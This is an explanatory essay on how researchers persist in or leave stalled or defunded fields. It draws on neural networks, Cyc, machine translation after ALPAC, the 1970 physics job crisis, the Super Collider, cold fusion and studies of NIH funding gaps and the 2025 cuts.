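*Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), the English version of their history, also maps the 100 authors cited most often in 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence". An algorithm that groups authors who are often cited together divides them into two tight clusters, one of symbolic researchers and one of neural-network researchers. This separation would have protected neural-network researchers from the opinion of symbolic researchers, because they could find readers and reviewers within their own cluster.

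They also had their own meeting, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, which began in Denver in 1987 with about 750 people. By the 2010s it was much larger than the main American AI conference, and many machine-learning specialists did not need the approval of AI researchers. Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM that when the chair of the leading European AI conference invited machine-learning specialists onto its programme committee in 2011, few were interested.

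The name "machine learning" helped neural-network researchers carry on, as "pattern recognition" had earlier. Both were established names for research communities, so researchers who used them were not necessarily disguising their work. Two of the seven members of Manchester's AI group worked on neural networks in 1994, and the university's specialists in the subject came from electrical engineering and physics.

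### What did CIFAR pay for?

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds groups of researchers across universities and disciplines, supported Hinton long before neural networks were fashionable. He told CIFAR that he moved to Canada in 1987 partly because it offered him a fellowship. Haigh writes that he also objected to American computer scientists' involvement in Ronald Reagan's missile-defence programme. Canada's national research council for science and engineering also supported his work.

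In 2004 Hinton, Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which Hinton led for ten years. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) lists eleven early members, including LeCun, Andrew Ng, Max Welling and Richard Zemel. The proposal was to study how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to build computers that learn in similar ways. Like the researchers of the 1970s, the programme's members could justify neural networks as a way to understand the brain even if AI specialists doubted them.

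The programme's budget is uncertain. The online history *AI in Canada* puts it at roughly C$1 million a year, but Sandusky's history, written for CIFAR, gives no figure. Split equally among eleven people, C$1 million would be about C$90,000 each, enough for a student or two and some travel but not for a laboratory. According to Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams*, CIFAR programmes run for five years and most are renewed at least once, so a member could take on a doctoral student without expecting the money to run out the following year.

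CIFAR's more distinctive contribution was to bring scattered researchers together and train newcomers. Its first summer school, in 2005, had 28 students, and more than 2,700 people have attended since. CIFAR also says, as one would expect, that it kept the field alive, but Hinton, Bengio and LeCun already had professorships in 2004 and would probably have gone on working without it.

The name "deep learning" spread from the same circle. "Deep" refers to the many layers between input and output. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published a way to train what they called "deep belief nets", and "deep learning" became common among researchers over the next few years. This was partly relabelling, since the networks descended from those of the 1980s and the new term didn't carry their bad reputation. But the term also described something the group was doing differently, and the CIFAR programme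 kept "neural" in its title throughout this period.

Evidence that persuaded outsiders soon followed. In 2009 Hinton and two students took only months at Microsoft to match a speech-recognition system that the company had been developing for more than a decade. Hinton and two other students built AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner, which ran on graphics processors that provided a lot of computing power cheaply.

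### Are the stubborn usually right?

The story of Hinton and his colleagues doesn't prove that persistence works, though it is often told that way, because writers may remember only the research programmes that revived. Suppose that 100 programmes are out of fashion, a few people persist with each, and 5 eventually revive. A persister has a 5 percent chance of being right, but if writers remember only the 5 revivals, readers will hear only about persisters who were right.

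The distortion remains large even if people remember some of the failures. Let a be the share of revived programmes that people remember and b the share of failed ones. Among the remembered programmes, the share that revived is

5a ÷ (5a + 95b)

If 5 in 100 unfashionable research programmes revive, and people remember all the revivals but only 2 percent of the failures, then about 72 percent of the programmes they remember (5 ÷ 6.9) are revivals. The true revival rate is unknown, because nobody has a list of the programmes that were out of fashion in 1970.

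Persistence can be reasonable even when few stalled programmes revive. A funder who supports 100 programmes cheaply can do well if only five revive, provided one of them is as valuable as deep learning. A researcher usually gets to try only one. That risk is tolerable for a tenured professor whose experiments cost little, but it may end the career of someone on a two-year contract.

A field's revival also doesn't vindicate everyone who stayed. Rosenblatt died 15 years before backpropagation became popular. Fukushima's layered vision networks anticipated the convolutional networks that LeCun made practical, while Grossberg's theories had much less influence on deep learning. Some people who left also did well. Marr's work shaped the study of vision, and Widrow's filters were already in use around the world when he returned to neural networks and was welcomed as a pioneer.

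Rappa and Debackere's survey shows how easily research on persistence can exclude the people who gave up. In 1990 they wrote to researchers who had published on neural networks in 1988 or 1989, and 720 replied. The quarter who had entered earliest planned to stay for more than ten years at the current rate of progress, against two to five years for the rest. They also said that the availability of funding and the opinions of leading researchers had mattered less in their decision to enter. But the survey missed anyone who had joined in 1975 and left in 1980, so it can't show whether early entrants were more determined to begin with or only appeared so because the less determined had already left. The respondents were also answering during a boom, when it was easy to say they would stay another ten years.

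The later entrants' answers may be more useful for prediction. If they followed their plans, many would have left by 1995, before or around the time interest in neural networks faded again.

### Forty years of Cyc

Doug Lenat persisted as stubbornly as any connectionist. In 1984 he began Cyc, a collection of common-sense knowledge with entries such as "You have to be awake to eat." He expected that once people had entered enough by hand, the program would understand ordinary text and learn the rest by reading. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) recalls starting with "little chance of success, but seeing no alternative but to try". By 1995 Cyc had about a million hand-written entries, and he had very high hopes for the next ten years.

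Lenat's company Cycorp won its first substantial government contract in 1996, two years after Cyc left the MCC consortium, its original backer, according to MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp*. Lenat spoke of Cyc's "doneness" in MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), as another company prepared to sell it. He worked on Cyc until he died in 2023.

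Cyc grew far beyond its early targets but did not produce the expected result. In 1986 Lenat estimated that it would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work. In *Cyc*, a critical history of the project, Liu puts the totals at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. Cycorp did find paying customers, so Lenat's persistence kept a research team employed.

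Cyc was smaller than MCC, which employed 400 to 450 people, most of them on other work. Lenat's own figure for Cyc's first eleven years, "a person-century", averages about nine full-time people. Liu's totals for money and labour appear to cover Cyc alone, since 2,000 person-years over forty years is about 50 people at a time, whereas the whole of MCC would have done that much work in five years. The two totals work out at exactly $100,000 per person-year, so someone may have calculated one from the other.

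Lenat had a serious argument for his method. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", a reader knows that "they" means the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Lenat argued in 1995 that a computer could not work this out from statistics about which words occur together, and would first need to know something about police and demonstrators. Neural networks trained to predict text now routinely answer such questions, although nobody wrote that knowledge down for them.

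## What happened to researchers in other fields that stalled or lost their funding?

Losing money seems to have driven more people out of research than losing confidence did. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that particle physicists still wanted, and by one estimate about half of its physicists found work outside their field. Machine translation researchers had been losing confidence for years when their American funding collapsed in 1966, yet many of the leading ones stayed in research and turned to other problems of language. American physicists lost jobs around 1970 even though their science was flourishing. After 1989, researchers stopped believing in cold fusion before it had received much money. Of these cases, only the Super Collider has even a rough estimate of how many people left.

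### Machine translation was shrinking before the ALPAC report

Lenat's argument about the police and the demonstrators resembles one that Yehoshua Bar-Hillel made against machine translation in 1960. Bar-Hillel worked in the field himself and had organised its first conference in 1952. His example was "The box was in the pen". A reader knows that "pen" means an enclosure here, because boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel thought no program could know such things without a vast encyclopedia. According to *Machine translation over fifty years* (Hutchins, 2001), the argument carried much weight at the time.

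The government sponsors of machine translation set up ALPAC in April 1964. Two of its members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked in the field and become disillusioned with it, as Hutchins recounts in *ALPAC* (1996). The committee concluded that American agencies didn't need computers to translate Russian. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used only about 300 of them in an average month. Computer output usually needed a human editor, which could make it slower and more expensive than human translation. ALPAC recommended money for translators' tools and for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, but saw no case for large-scale support of machine translation.

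The histories of the individual groups suggest that American research did not stop when the report came out in November 1966, though people often say it did. Harry Josselson, who ran the group at Wayne State University, described twelve American groups in *Automatic Translation of Languages Since 1960* (Josselson, 1971). The table combines his account with Hutchins's dates.

| Group | What happened to its work on translation |
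|---|---|
| University of Washington | Ended in 1962 |
| University of Michigan | Ended in 1962 |
| Georgetown University | Had no funding after 1963, but resumed in 1965 |
| RAND Corporation | Broadened into theoretical linguistics from about 1963 |
| Harvard University | Ended in 1964, when the group turned to sentence analysis and mathematical models of language |
| National Bureau of Standards | Ended in 1964 |
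| MIT | Ended in 1965 |
| Bunker-Ramo Corporation | Still active when ALPAC took evidence; end date unclear |
| University of California, Berkeley | Moved partly into other computer work on language, but continued with Chinese |
| Wayne State University | Continued until 1972 |
| University of Texas | Continued until 1975 and resumed in 1978 with money from Siemens |
| University of Pennsylvania | Studied sentence structure; translation was never its main aim |

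Excluding Pennsylvania, five of eleven groups had stopped working on translation before the ALPAC report appeared, and Georgetown, for many years the largest group, had temporarily lost its funding. Some sponsors may have withheld money while the committee deliberated, which could help explain the closures at Harvard, the National Bureau of Standards and MIT. But the Washington and Michigan groups closed, and Georgetown's funding ran out, before the committee existed.

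Victor Yngve, who led MIT's machine translation group and edited the field's journal, saw the same pattern in the articles he received. In *Final Report on the Journal MT* (Yngve, 1970), he describes a burst of enthusiasm in the late 1950s, then a slow decline as researchers discovered how hard the problem was. He also blamed competition from conference volumes and researchers' habit of sending results to sponsors instead of journals, so lost confidence doesn't fully explain the decline.

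The ALPAC report probably did the most damage to groups still working on machine translation and to people thinking of joining them. Yngve wrote that mechanical translation "became a dirty word". His journal received almost ten articles a year in the late 1950s but only four a year after the report, and he closed it in 1970. Jonathan Slocum was an expert on processing language by computer when the University of Texas hired him to run its translation project in 1979. But he recalls in *Later Years* that he knew "virtually nothing" about machine translation, and he attributes this to ALPAC. Earlier researchers' knowledge had not been passed on to the next generation, as also happened with Peter Hart's expert systems for banks.

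### Moving into computational linguistics

Many translation researchers could change field without changing their work much. Hutchins writes that machine translation had served as an "umbrella" for nearly all of what people now call computational linguistics. Someone who had spent years writing a program to find the subject and object of Russian sentences could do much the same for English without mentioning translation, which was partly relabelling and partly a change of field.

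The professional association changed its name in a similar way. It began on 13 June 1962 as the Association for Machine Translation and Computational Linguistics, and dropped "Machine Translation" on 24 July 1968. Donald Walker, its president that year, says in *A Society in Transition* (Walker, 1982) that the main motive was a belief, which not everyone shared, that the field needed to address more basic problems first. He adds that members had already approved the shorter name in 1963, a year before ALPAC existed, but the vote didn't count because it had not followed the association's constitution. ALPAC probably made the change easier to pass in 1968.

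Much of the leadership stayed in place when the association changed its name. *Reflections on 20 Years of the ACL* (Walker, 1982) lists Josselson as secretary-treasurer from 1963 to 1971 and Yngve as editor of the journal until it ended. Hays, one of ALPAC's two disillusioned members, founded the journal's successor in 1974.

The association's membership also grew, from about 100 initially (according to EPFL, a Swiss university) to 583 in 1970 (by Yngve's count). Without a figure for 1966, we can't tell whether it dipped after the report. The totals also don't show how many of the original translation researchers were still there, and there seems to be no headcount of them. Yngve's list of the 92 people who wrote for the journal would be a good starting point for one, though it would miss programmers and assistants who never published.

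The new name, "computational linguistics", did not bring in much money at first. ALPAC's chairman had asked the National Science Foundation to support the field on a reasonably large scale, but Walker remembers that the argument seemed to frighten the funding agencies. In Yngve's view, related work had become "guilty by association". By the early 1980s, when Walker's colleagues were planning a conference on practical applications, they thought the term "computational linguistics" would put people off, so they chose "Applied Natural Language Processing".

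### Who kept working on translation?

Peter Toma left the Georgetown project in 1962 and founded a company. His later system, Systran, began translating Russian for the US Air Force in 1970, four years after ALPAC found no immediate prospect of useful machine translation. The European Commission bought an English–French version in 1976. Toma's customers were willing to use rough translations, or to pay someone to correct them.

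Researchers in other countries had different sponsors with different needs. ALPAC had considered only translating Russian for American agencies, but Canada had to publish in both English and French, and the European Community in several languages. The group at Grenoble in France, which had started in 1960, continued into the 1980s. Another began at Saarbrücken in Germany in 1967, just after ALPAC's report. A group in Montreal built Météo, which went into daily use in 1976. It avoided most of the difficulties Bar-Hillel had identified because it translated only weather forecasts, which have a small vocabulary and simple sentences.

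Hutchins thinks ALPAC was right about the poor quality of the translations but too narrow in its view of who might want them. Winfred Lehmann, who led the Texas group, objected that when a new heart pump fails at first, doctors keep experimenting with it rather than shelving it and going back to theory. His comparison assumes that machine translation was nearly good enough, which ALPAC doubted.

American government support for machine translation took about two decades to return. By then, researchers at IBM were trying an approach that they had borrowed from speech recognition and that owed little to the grammars of the 1960s. They used the Canadian parliament's debates in English and French to calculate how likely each word in one language was to correspond to each word in the other. About half of the phrases the system translated were acceptable, which surprised most people in the field.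 The groups that had kept working in Canada and Europe preserved the subject, but this breakthrough came from IBM.

### American physics ran out of jobs

American universities had trained many more physicists than employers would hire once Cold War spending fell. Yet few physicists around 1970 doubted that physics was making progress, and the next decade brought major advances in the standard model, the theory of elementary particles and the forces between them.

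*Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (Kaiser, 2012) compares the boom to a speculative bubble. In the 1950s, officials and journalists repeated a claim that the Soviet Union was producing two to three times as many science and engineering graduates as the United States. The figure came from a careful study of Soviet education, but it held only for engineering, agriculture and health combined. In physics, the United States was ahead by two to one. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Congress paid for about 1,750 new graduate fellowships a year, at a time when American universities were awarding only 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined.

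Support fell in the late 1960s for several reasons. Auditors at the Defense Department questioned whether basic research in universities was worth the money. The government stopped exempting graduate students from the military draft. Better relations with the Soviet Union and a weak economy then led to cuts in both defence and education. Registers from the American Institute of Physics's placement service show how quickly the job market worsened. The figures below come from Kaiser, Physics Today (2018) and, for 1970, a history published by the scientific society Optica.

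| Year | Jobs listed | Applicants | Applicants per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 514 | 449 | 0.9 |
| 1968 | 253 | 989 | 3.9 |
| 1970 | 63 | 1,010 | 16 |
| 1971 | 53 | 1,053 | 20 |

These ratios exaggerate the shortage, because many physicists found work in other ways. In 1969, 30 percent of job-seekers with new physics doctorates had received no offers, but 70 percent had at least one, which is more than a register with about four applicants for every job would suggest.

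The number of new physics doctorates didn't peak until 1971, at least three years after jobs became scarce, because students who had started during the boom were still finishing. By 1980 it had fallen 47 percent, while the total for all subjects had fallen only 8 percent. Physics had the steepest fall, but mathematics fell 42 percent and history 39 percent. The Pentagon had never hired many historians, so cuts in military research can't fully explain these declines.

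The profession could still have grown after a fall of this size. Physics Today (1971) reported that 1,300 new PhDs joined a total of 14,300 in 1970, an entry rate of about 9 percent. With 47 percent fewer newcomers, that rate would drop to just under 5 percent, and the number of physicists would still rise unless more than about one in twenty left or retired each year. Department chairmen reported sudden cuts of 15 to 40 percent in graduate admissions and faculty hiring, so the cuts fell mainly on people trying to enter the profession.

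It is much less clear where the unlucky ones went. School teaching had been a fallback, but the teacher shortage was over. According to Strassenburg (1970), who ran a review of the job market, industrial employers complained that young physicists were too specialised and looked down on applied research. The editor of Physics Today wrote in June 1969 that finding a job was a responsibility he would rather "leave to the physicist himself". A graduate student replied that it was dishonest to encourage people to study physics and then disown them.

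The physics institute began surveying unemployment in late 1970. The survey covered recent graduates, postdocs and people who had registered as job-seekers, so it would have missed experienced physicists who went straight into other occupations. Physics Today's later history says the crisis forced many qualified researchers out, but gives no total.

Others stayed in research on worse terms. Physics departments that could not afford permanent staff offered short postdoctoral contracts, and the practice outlasted the crisis. By 2004, two-thirds of new physics PhDs expected to take a temporary post. A postdoc who spends six years on short contracts and then joins a bank appears to leave after six years, although the shortage of permanent jobs that pushed them out was there from the start.

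### The Super Collider's physicists lost their employer

On 21 October 1993, a House-Senate committee voted to end the Super Collider, which was under construction in Texas. According to AIP's *Looking Back* (1993), the project had already cost more than $2 billion, and critics in Congress had repeatedly attacked its rising price. Time's *The $2 Billion Hole* reports that the estimated cost rose from $5 billion originally to a final figure of up to $11 billion.

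Particle physicists still believed in the Superconducting Super Collider when it was cancelled. Its main purpose was to find the Higgs boson, a particle that the standard model predicted but nobody had detected. Leon Lederman, a former director of the Fermilab accelerator laboratory, called the cancellation "a tragedy for the field and for everyone in it" in Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994). Time reported that many scientists in other fields resented spending so much on so few researchers.

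*Waxahachie Site Finds No Takers as SSC Physicists Move On* (Physics Today, 1995) followed up the laboratory's staff nearly two years later. The laboratory had employed 190 physicists with doctorates, and the last of them left for a new job in mid-June 1995. The article reports that many had left physics altogether, and cites an October 1994 estimate in *Science* that about half had found work outside the field.

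This is the best figure for any of the four cases, but it is rough. *Science* made its estimate only a year after the vote, when some staff were still winding up the laboratory. "Outside the field" could mean outside particle physics, in which case some of the 95 were still doing research in other fields. The 190 also don't include engineers, technicians and office staff.

The physicists whom the reporter interviewed had very different prospects:

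- Fred Gilman, the laboratory's deputy director, became a professor at Carnegie Mellon University.
- Jim Dunlea, who had finished his doctorate in 1987, saw little future in particle physics and joined a business consulting firm, where he worked on a project for Fidelity Investments. He had struggled to explain his skills to employers, but the firm's president happened to be a former physicist.
- John McGill, an accelerator specialist, spent a year shutting down the laboratory's computers. He still saw a few openings in accelerator research, and wondered whether his colleagues had overreacted.
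- George Yost, who had helped lead one of the detector projects, taught himself a programming language. He planned to live on contract work while he looked for a permanent job in physics.

University physicists who had been building equipment for the machine were better off. The Harvard Crimson's *Supercollider's Cancellation Changes Physicists' Lives* describes a Harvard team that was less than three weeks from mass-producing detector parts. The professors had lost a project but still had their posts, and one planned to keep the assembly line running on a small scale to prove that the design worked.

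The staff in Texas could not easily stay together and find a new purpose. Charles Rosen's group had done so in the 1960s, but they had an institute, SRI, to employ them while they looked for a new sponsor. People suggested 30 or 40 new uses for the Texas site, and the Department of Energy reviewed nine of them but had no money for any. Texas agreed to a cancer-treatment centre, then refused to pay its running costs.

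The Scientist's *Notebook* reported that American particle physicists soon looked to the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator that the European laboratory CERN was planning in Switzerland. Physicists there found the Higgs boson in 2012, nineteen years after the cancellation. But Michael Riordan, a physicist and historian, said in Inside Science's *Superconducting Super Collider* (2017) that American funding for particle physics had been flat or falling since the cancellation. Someone like Dunlea, who left in 1994 because he saw little future there, may have judged his own prospects correctly even though the science succeeded.

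### Cold fusion lost its credibility within months

On 23 March 1989, two electrochemists at the University of Utah, Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar of water. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. The apparatus gave off more heat than they could explain by chemistry, so they believed that deuterium atoms were entering a palladium electrode and fusing into helium.

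Physicists had strong reasons for doubt. Atomic nuclei repel each other, and conventional fusion experiments heat them to millions of degrees to overcome this. Fusion should also have produced gamma rays, which nobody detected. Most other laboratories that tried to repeat the experiment failed. Within months, most scientists had concluded that the reported heat was a mistake or too inconsistent to mean anything.

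Nobody seems to have counted the people who worked on cold fusion in 1989 and then stopped. Most of them probably lost little, because a physicist or chemist who had spent a few weeks on it already had another subject to go back to. Wolfgang Rueckner, for example, ran an inconclusive experiment in a Harvard physics laboratory that spring, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Cold Fusion Studies Continue* (1989). Hardly anyone had trained for years to work only on cold fusion, so a count of authors would show a collapse even though few careers probably ended.

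In October 1989, about 50 researchers agreed at a meeting to urge their colleagues to continue working on cold fusion, although they doubted that it would lead to cheap energy. Anderson reported in *Clandestine NSF Panel Warms To Cold Fusion* that one federal agency had ended hopes of public funding, but that a panel of experts assembled by another agency revived them four months later.

The cold fusion researchers who persisted started their own conference series in 1990 and worked with very little funding. They also renamed the subject "low-energy nuclear reactions", or LENR. *The life and brutal death of a cold fusion crusader* (Eaves, 2016) calls this a rebranding. The new name avoids one that had become a synonym for junk science, and it lets researchers make a weaker claim, since a nuclear reaction need not be fusion. Outsiders still remembered the old name, and most articles on LENR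 still have "cold fusion" in the title.

The group of cold fusion researchers remained small. In Discover's *Whatever Happened to Cold Fusion?*, MIT physicist Peter Hagelstein estimated that about 20 experiments were worth following. In 2004 he and others persuaded the Department of Energy to look at the subject again. Its reviewers found the evidence thin but saw some justification for further, focused studies. *Cold fusion died 25 years ago, but the research lives on* (Ritter, 2016) found that a surprising number of people were still reporting unexplained heat and that several companies had announced products, none of which had appeared.

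When belief collapses this quickly, people who were not persuaded by the failed experiments are the most likely to stay. That probably makes it harder for the remaining group to correct its mistakes, because its most sceptical members left first. The philosopher Huw Price instead blames the wider scientific community. In an essay discussed in Why Evolution Is True's *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), he argues that cold fusion became a "reputation trap", a subject that scientists avoid because merely taking it seriously would harm their standing. If so, good evidence might be lacking partly because too few good researchers are looking for it.

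Google later paid for a fairly direct test of this idea. It spent about $10 million on a study in which some 30 students, postdocs and staff scientists at several respected institutions re-examined the original claim and some later ones. They published a progress report in *Nature* in 2019. UBC's *Scientists revisit the cold case of cold fusion* explains that they found no sign of cold fusion, though they learned more about how metals absorb hydrogen. Price may be right that scientists stayed away partly out of fear, but they don't seem to have missed much. The project also shows that a rich sponsor and well-known colleagues can make a disreputable subject safe enough for a student to work on.

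### How the four cases compare

The Super Collider's physicists had the most confidence in their research, but they seem to have left at the highest rate. Their salaries depended on a single project, and no other American employer needed 190 particle physicists at short notice. The translation researchers at Harvard and RAND had lost confidence in their original goal, but they could stay at the same institution and study grammar. People who tried cold fusion for a few months were usually paid to do other work.

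Four cases are too few to conclude much about exit rates, especially as the evidence differs so much between them. A reporter followed up the people on the Super Collider's staff list. If someone had done the same for every programmer and assistant on the twelve American translation projects, the losses there might look just as heavy.

| Case | What failed | Who left | Who stayed | Did the field recover? |
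|---|---|---|---|---|
| American machine translation, 1966 | Researchers' confidence from about 1960, then government money | No headcount. Five of eleven groups had stopped before the ALPAC report | Many leading researchers, mostly in computational linguistics. A few groups and companies kept translating | Yes, after about two decades. Work in Canada and Europe never stopped |
| American physics, about 1970 | Jobs and Cold War money, but not belief | No headcount. New PhDs suffered most | Probably most physicists with permanent posts, and many newcomers on short contracts | The science flourished, but new doctorates were still 47 percent below their peak in 1980 |
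| Super Collider, 1993 | The money for one project, but not particle physicists' belief in it | About half of 190 physicists, by a rough estimate | University collaborators, and staff who found other physics posts | The research succeeded at CERN, while American funding stayed flat or fell |
| Cold fusion, 1989 | Belief, within months | No headcount. Most people probably returned to their usual subjects | A small group, under the name LENR | No. Google's money brought in new researchers, but they found no cold fusion |

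## What do statistical studies show about who leaves when money or confidence goes?

When money stops, junior researchers leave far more often than professors. In the most detailed study of the question, a funding gap of more than a month raised the share of graduate students and postdocs without a job in the United States by about six percentage points, and the share of faculty by less than one. The effects of lost confidence are less well measured. After a journal retracts a paper, closely related topics get fewer new articles and less funding, but economists have tracked the papers and grants rather than the people. Other studies help explain why established researchers tend to stay put. Scientists who change topic usually produce less influential work, and persuading them to switch takes a lot of money.

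Most of this evidence comes from medicine and biology, where money was plentiful overall and few people doubted the science. So it is better at showing who is exposed to a shock than at predicting how many people would leave a field that had stalled completely.

### A month without a grant

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, awards much of its funding as R01 grants. These usually last four or five years, and the professor who runs the laboratory then applies for renewal. The renewal can arrive late, for instance because the first application fails or Congress hasn't passed a budget. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) compared people whose laboratories went without the money for more than 30 days with the staff of laboratories whose grants continued without a gap. They linked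 universities' payment records, which show whom each grant was paying, to tax and earnings records.

Graduate students and postdocs move on all the time, so the number who left after a gap says little by itself. The calculation therefore subtracts the ordinary turnover:

effect of a gap = (change in laboratories with a gap) − (change in laboratories without one)

If the share of people with no US job rose by 14 percentage points in the first group and by 8 in the second, the effect would be 6 points.

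In laboratories that depended on a single R01, the funding gap raised the share of all staff with no US job by 3 percentage points, or 40 percent. Without the gap, about 7 or 8 people in every 100 would have had no US job, compared with 10 or 11 with it. The effect differed greatly between career stages.

| Group | Extra people with no US job, per 100 hit by a gap |
|---|---|
| Graduate students and postdocs | 6.1 |
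| Faculty | 0.3 |

If 100 such laboratories, each with one professor and five trainees, all had a funding gap, about 30 of the 500 trainees would lose their places in the US workforce as a result, but probably none of the professors would.

Having no US job can mean unemployment, a job abroad or a decision to stop working. Tham and colleagues used the 2020 census and publication records to tell these apart. About half of the people pushed out of US employment seem to have left the country for good. As a group, those pushed out were about 90 percent less likely to publish in a given year, so few can have continued their research elsewhere. But a postdoc who left biology for a US software sales job would still count as employed, so six in 100 may understate how many trainees left research.

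Laboratories with several grants showed no such effect, presumably because a professor can move a postdoc from one grant to another for a few months. This suggests that a researcher's risk depends on the laboratory's finances as well as on seniority.

The main weakness is that funding gaps aren't random. A laboratory whose renewal took two attempts may already have been in decline, and the subtraction removes only differences that stay constant over time. But the gaps were temporary, and the system was still funding the same kind of work, so a funder that withdrew for good would probably drive out more people.

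A single failed application can also end a career. *Funding Landscape of Early-Career Scientists* (2026), a review written for space physicists, cites two studies that compared young applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly lost. The two groups had almost the same scores, so luck explains much of who won. Bol and colleagues (2018) found that Dutch winners collected more than twice as much research money over the next eight years, partly because the losers stopped applying. Wang and colleagues (2019) found that a near miss for an R01 predicted a more than 10 percent chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system, though some of those people may have found other sponsors.

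Wang and colleagues also found that the near-miss applicants who stayed did better in the long run than the narrow winners. The researchers could not fully explain the difference by weaker candidates dropping out. The result covers only the people who stayed, and nobody knows what the others would have discovered, so it doesn't show that rejection is good for a field.

### What has happened since the American cuts of 2025?

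In early 2025 the NIH unexpectedly terminated 2,291 active grants and withdrew $2.45 billion. Oliveira, Huang and colleagues studied the public records of these grants in *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (2026). The cuts reached every region and type of institution, but they disproportionately affected early-career investigators, from trainees to assistant professors. The figures don't show how many of the researchers who lost grants then left.

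The agency's total budget shows little of this, Kim (2026) reported in *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show*. One reason is that the government used to pay for most grants a year at a time, but now pays for more of them in full at the start. With the same $50 million, an agency can start 100 five-year grants worth $500,000 a year each if it pays by the year, but only 20 if it pays in full at the start. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) report in *Before the Exodus?* that the NIH's spending had largely caught up by the end of the 2025 budget year, but it had made about 3,500 fewer grants than in an average year of the previous decade. A researcher looking for a first grant would have noticed the drop in grants much more than the total spending.

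Congress later rejected most of the cuts the administration had proposed for 2026, including a 47 percent cut to NASA's science budget. Many early surveys therefore recorded reactions to threatened losses as well as actual ones.

Eos' *Majority of Polled Scientists Considering Leaving United States* describes a March 2025 poll by the journal *Nature* in which three-quarters of 1,600 respondents said they were considering leaving the country. People chose whether to answer, and those thinking of leaving had more reason to. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur had a better sample, because they had already listed the members of 2,466 biomedical laboratories for a study of management. They asked graduate students and postdocs about their plans "now" and six months earlier. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, a fall of 22 percentage points.

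Only 916 people replied, a response rate of 8.3 percent, and they had to remember how they used to feel. Angry people may remember the past too fondly. This could be checked for 262 people who had answered a question about their PhD satisfaction before the cuts, but there were no earlier answers about staying in academia or the country.

Records of what people did are scarcer than surveys of what they intended. *More US Trained Physics PhDs are Leaving the US* (Mulvey, 2026) has some of the best, from an annual American Institute of Physics survey that asks new PhDs where they are living the winter after they graduate. If they don't reply, the institute asks their supervisors. The table lists these figures beside the surveys of intentions.

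| What people said or did | Who | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Considered leaving the US | Respondents to *Nature*'s poll | 75% |
| Expected to stay in the US | Young biomedical scientists | Down 21 points in six months |
| Applied for jobs abroad, January to March 2025 | US users of *Nature*'s jobs board | 32% more applications than a year earlier |
| Lived abroad after a physics PhD | Non-US citizens | 16% of the 2023–24 class, 29% of the 2024–25 class |
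| Lived abroad after a physics PhD | US citizens | 9% of the 2023–24 class, 12% of the 2024–25 class |

The figure for job applications comes from a summary of *Nature*'s analysis published by the AAU, a university association. One postdoc can send twenty applications, so the figure doesn't show how many more people were looking for jobs.

Departures rose, but by much less than stated intentions would suggest. Among US citizens in the biomedical survey, the share likely to stay in the country fell by about 16 points, whereas the share of American physics graduates who moved abroad rose by 3. For non-citizens, the figures were about 31 and 13 points. This comparison is only a rough guide to how often intentions lead to departures, because physicists and biologists may have behaved differently and people need time to arrange a move.

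Even the observed increase was not all due to the cuts. Zhang (2026) gives an extra year of figures for US citizens: 5 percent of the 2022–23 class had gone abroad, before the rise to 9 and then 12 percent. More than half of the increase came from a class that graduated before the new administration took office. For non-citizens, visa policy changed at the same time as funding was cut, and the survey had no question about why people had left.

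Leaving the country is also different from leaving research. *Meet the researchers leaving the US because of Trump's funding cuts* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes Halley Froehlich, who studies how farmed and wild seafood responds to climate change. She moved to Finland partly because of delayed grants and continues the same work at the University of Helsinki. She persisted in her field, but a count of researchers in the US would record a loss. Universities described losing one or two leading professors each, but Ramakrishnan found no way to measure the change nationally.

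Surveys of laboratories can make departures seem more common than they are. *13 Percent of NIH Researchers Reported That Their Labs Lost Researchers* (Ostertag, 2026) cites a survey of 1,000 NIH-funded researchers, 13 percent of whom said their laboratory had lost people to other countries because of the funding changes. If each laboratory had eight members and each affected one lost a single person, the losses would be 130 people out of 8,000, or about 1.6 percent. In the same survey, 14 percent said immigration policies had made people turn down offers to join NIH-supported laboratories, so the damage to recruitment may have been as widespread as the losses.

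The largest recorded departures were from the government. The Genetic Literacy Project's *10,000 scientists gone* (2026) reprints the journal *Science*'s analysis of people with doctorates in science and related subjects who left 14 federal agencies. On average, the agencies lost about three times as many of these people in 2025 as in 2024. At the NIH, the number rose from 421 to more than 1,100. KFF Health News puts the NIH's total loss, including staff without doctorates, at about 4,400 people, more than a fifth of its workforce.

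Many of the people who left had years of experience, so these departures don't fit the pattern of juniors leaving while seniors stay. But these staff worked directly for the organisation that was shrinking, and the administration was offering federal staff incentives to resign or retire early. The Super Collider's physicists were in a similar position when their laboratory closed.

### What a retraction does to nearby research

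A journal retracts a paper when the editors or authors decide that readers should no longer rely on it. Economists can use retractions to study lost confidence, because the date of a retraction marks when part of a field became suspect. Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014), in *Retractions*, examined more than 1,100 cases. For each one, they found earlier articles on closely related topics and compared their citations after the retraction with those of matched articles elsewhere.

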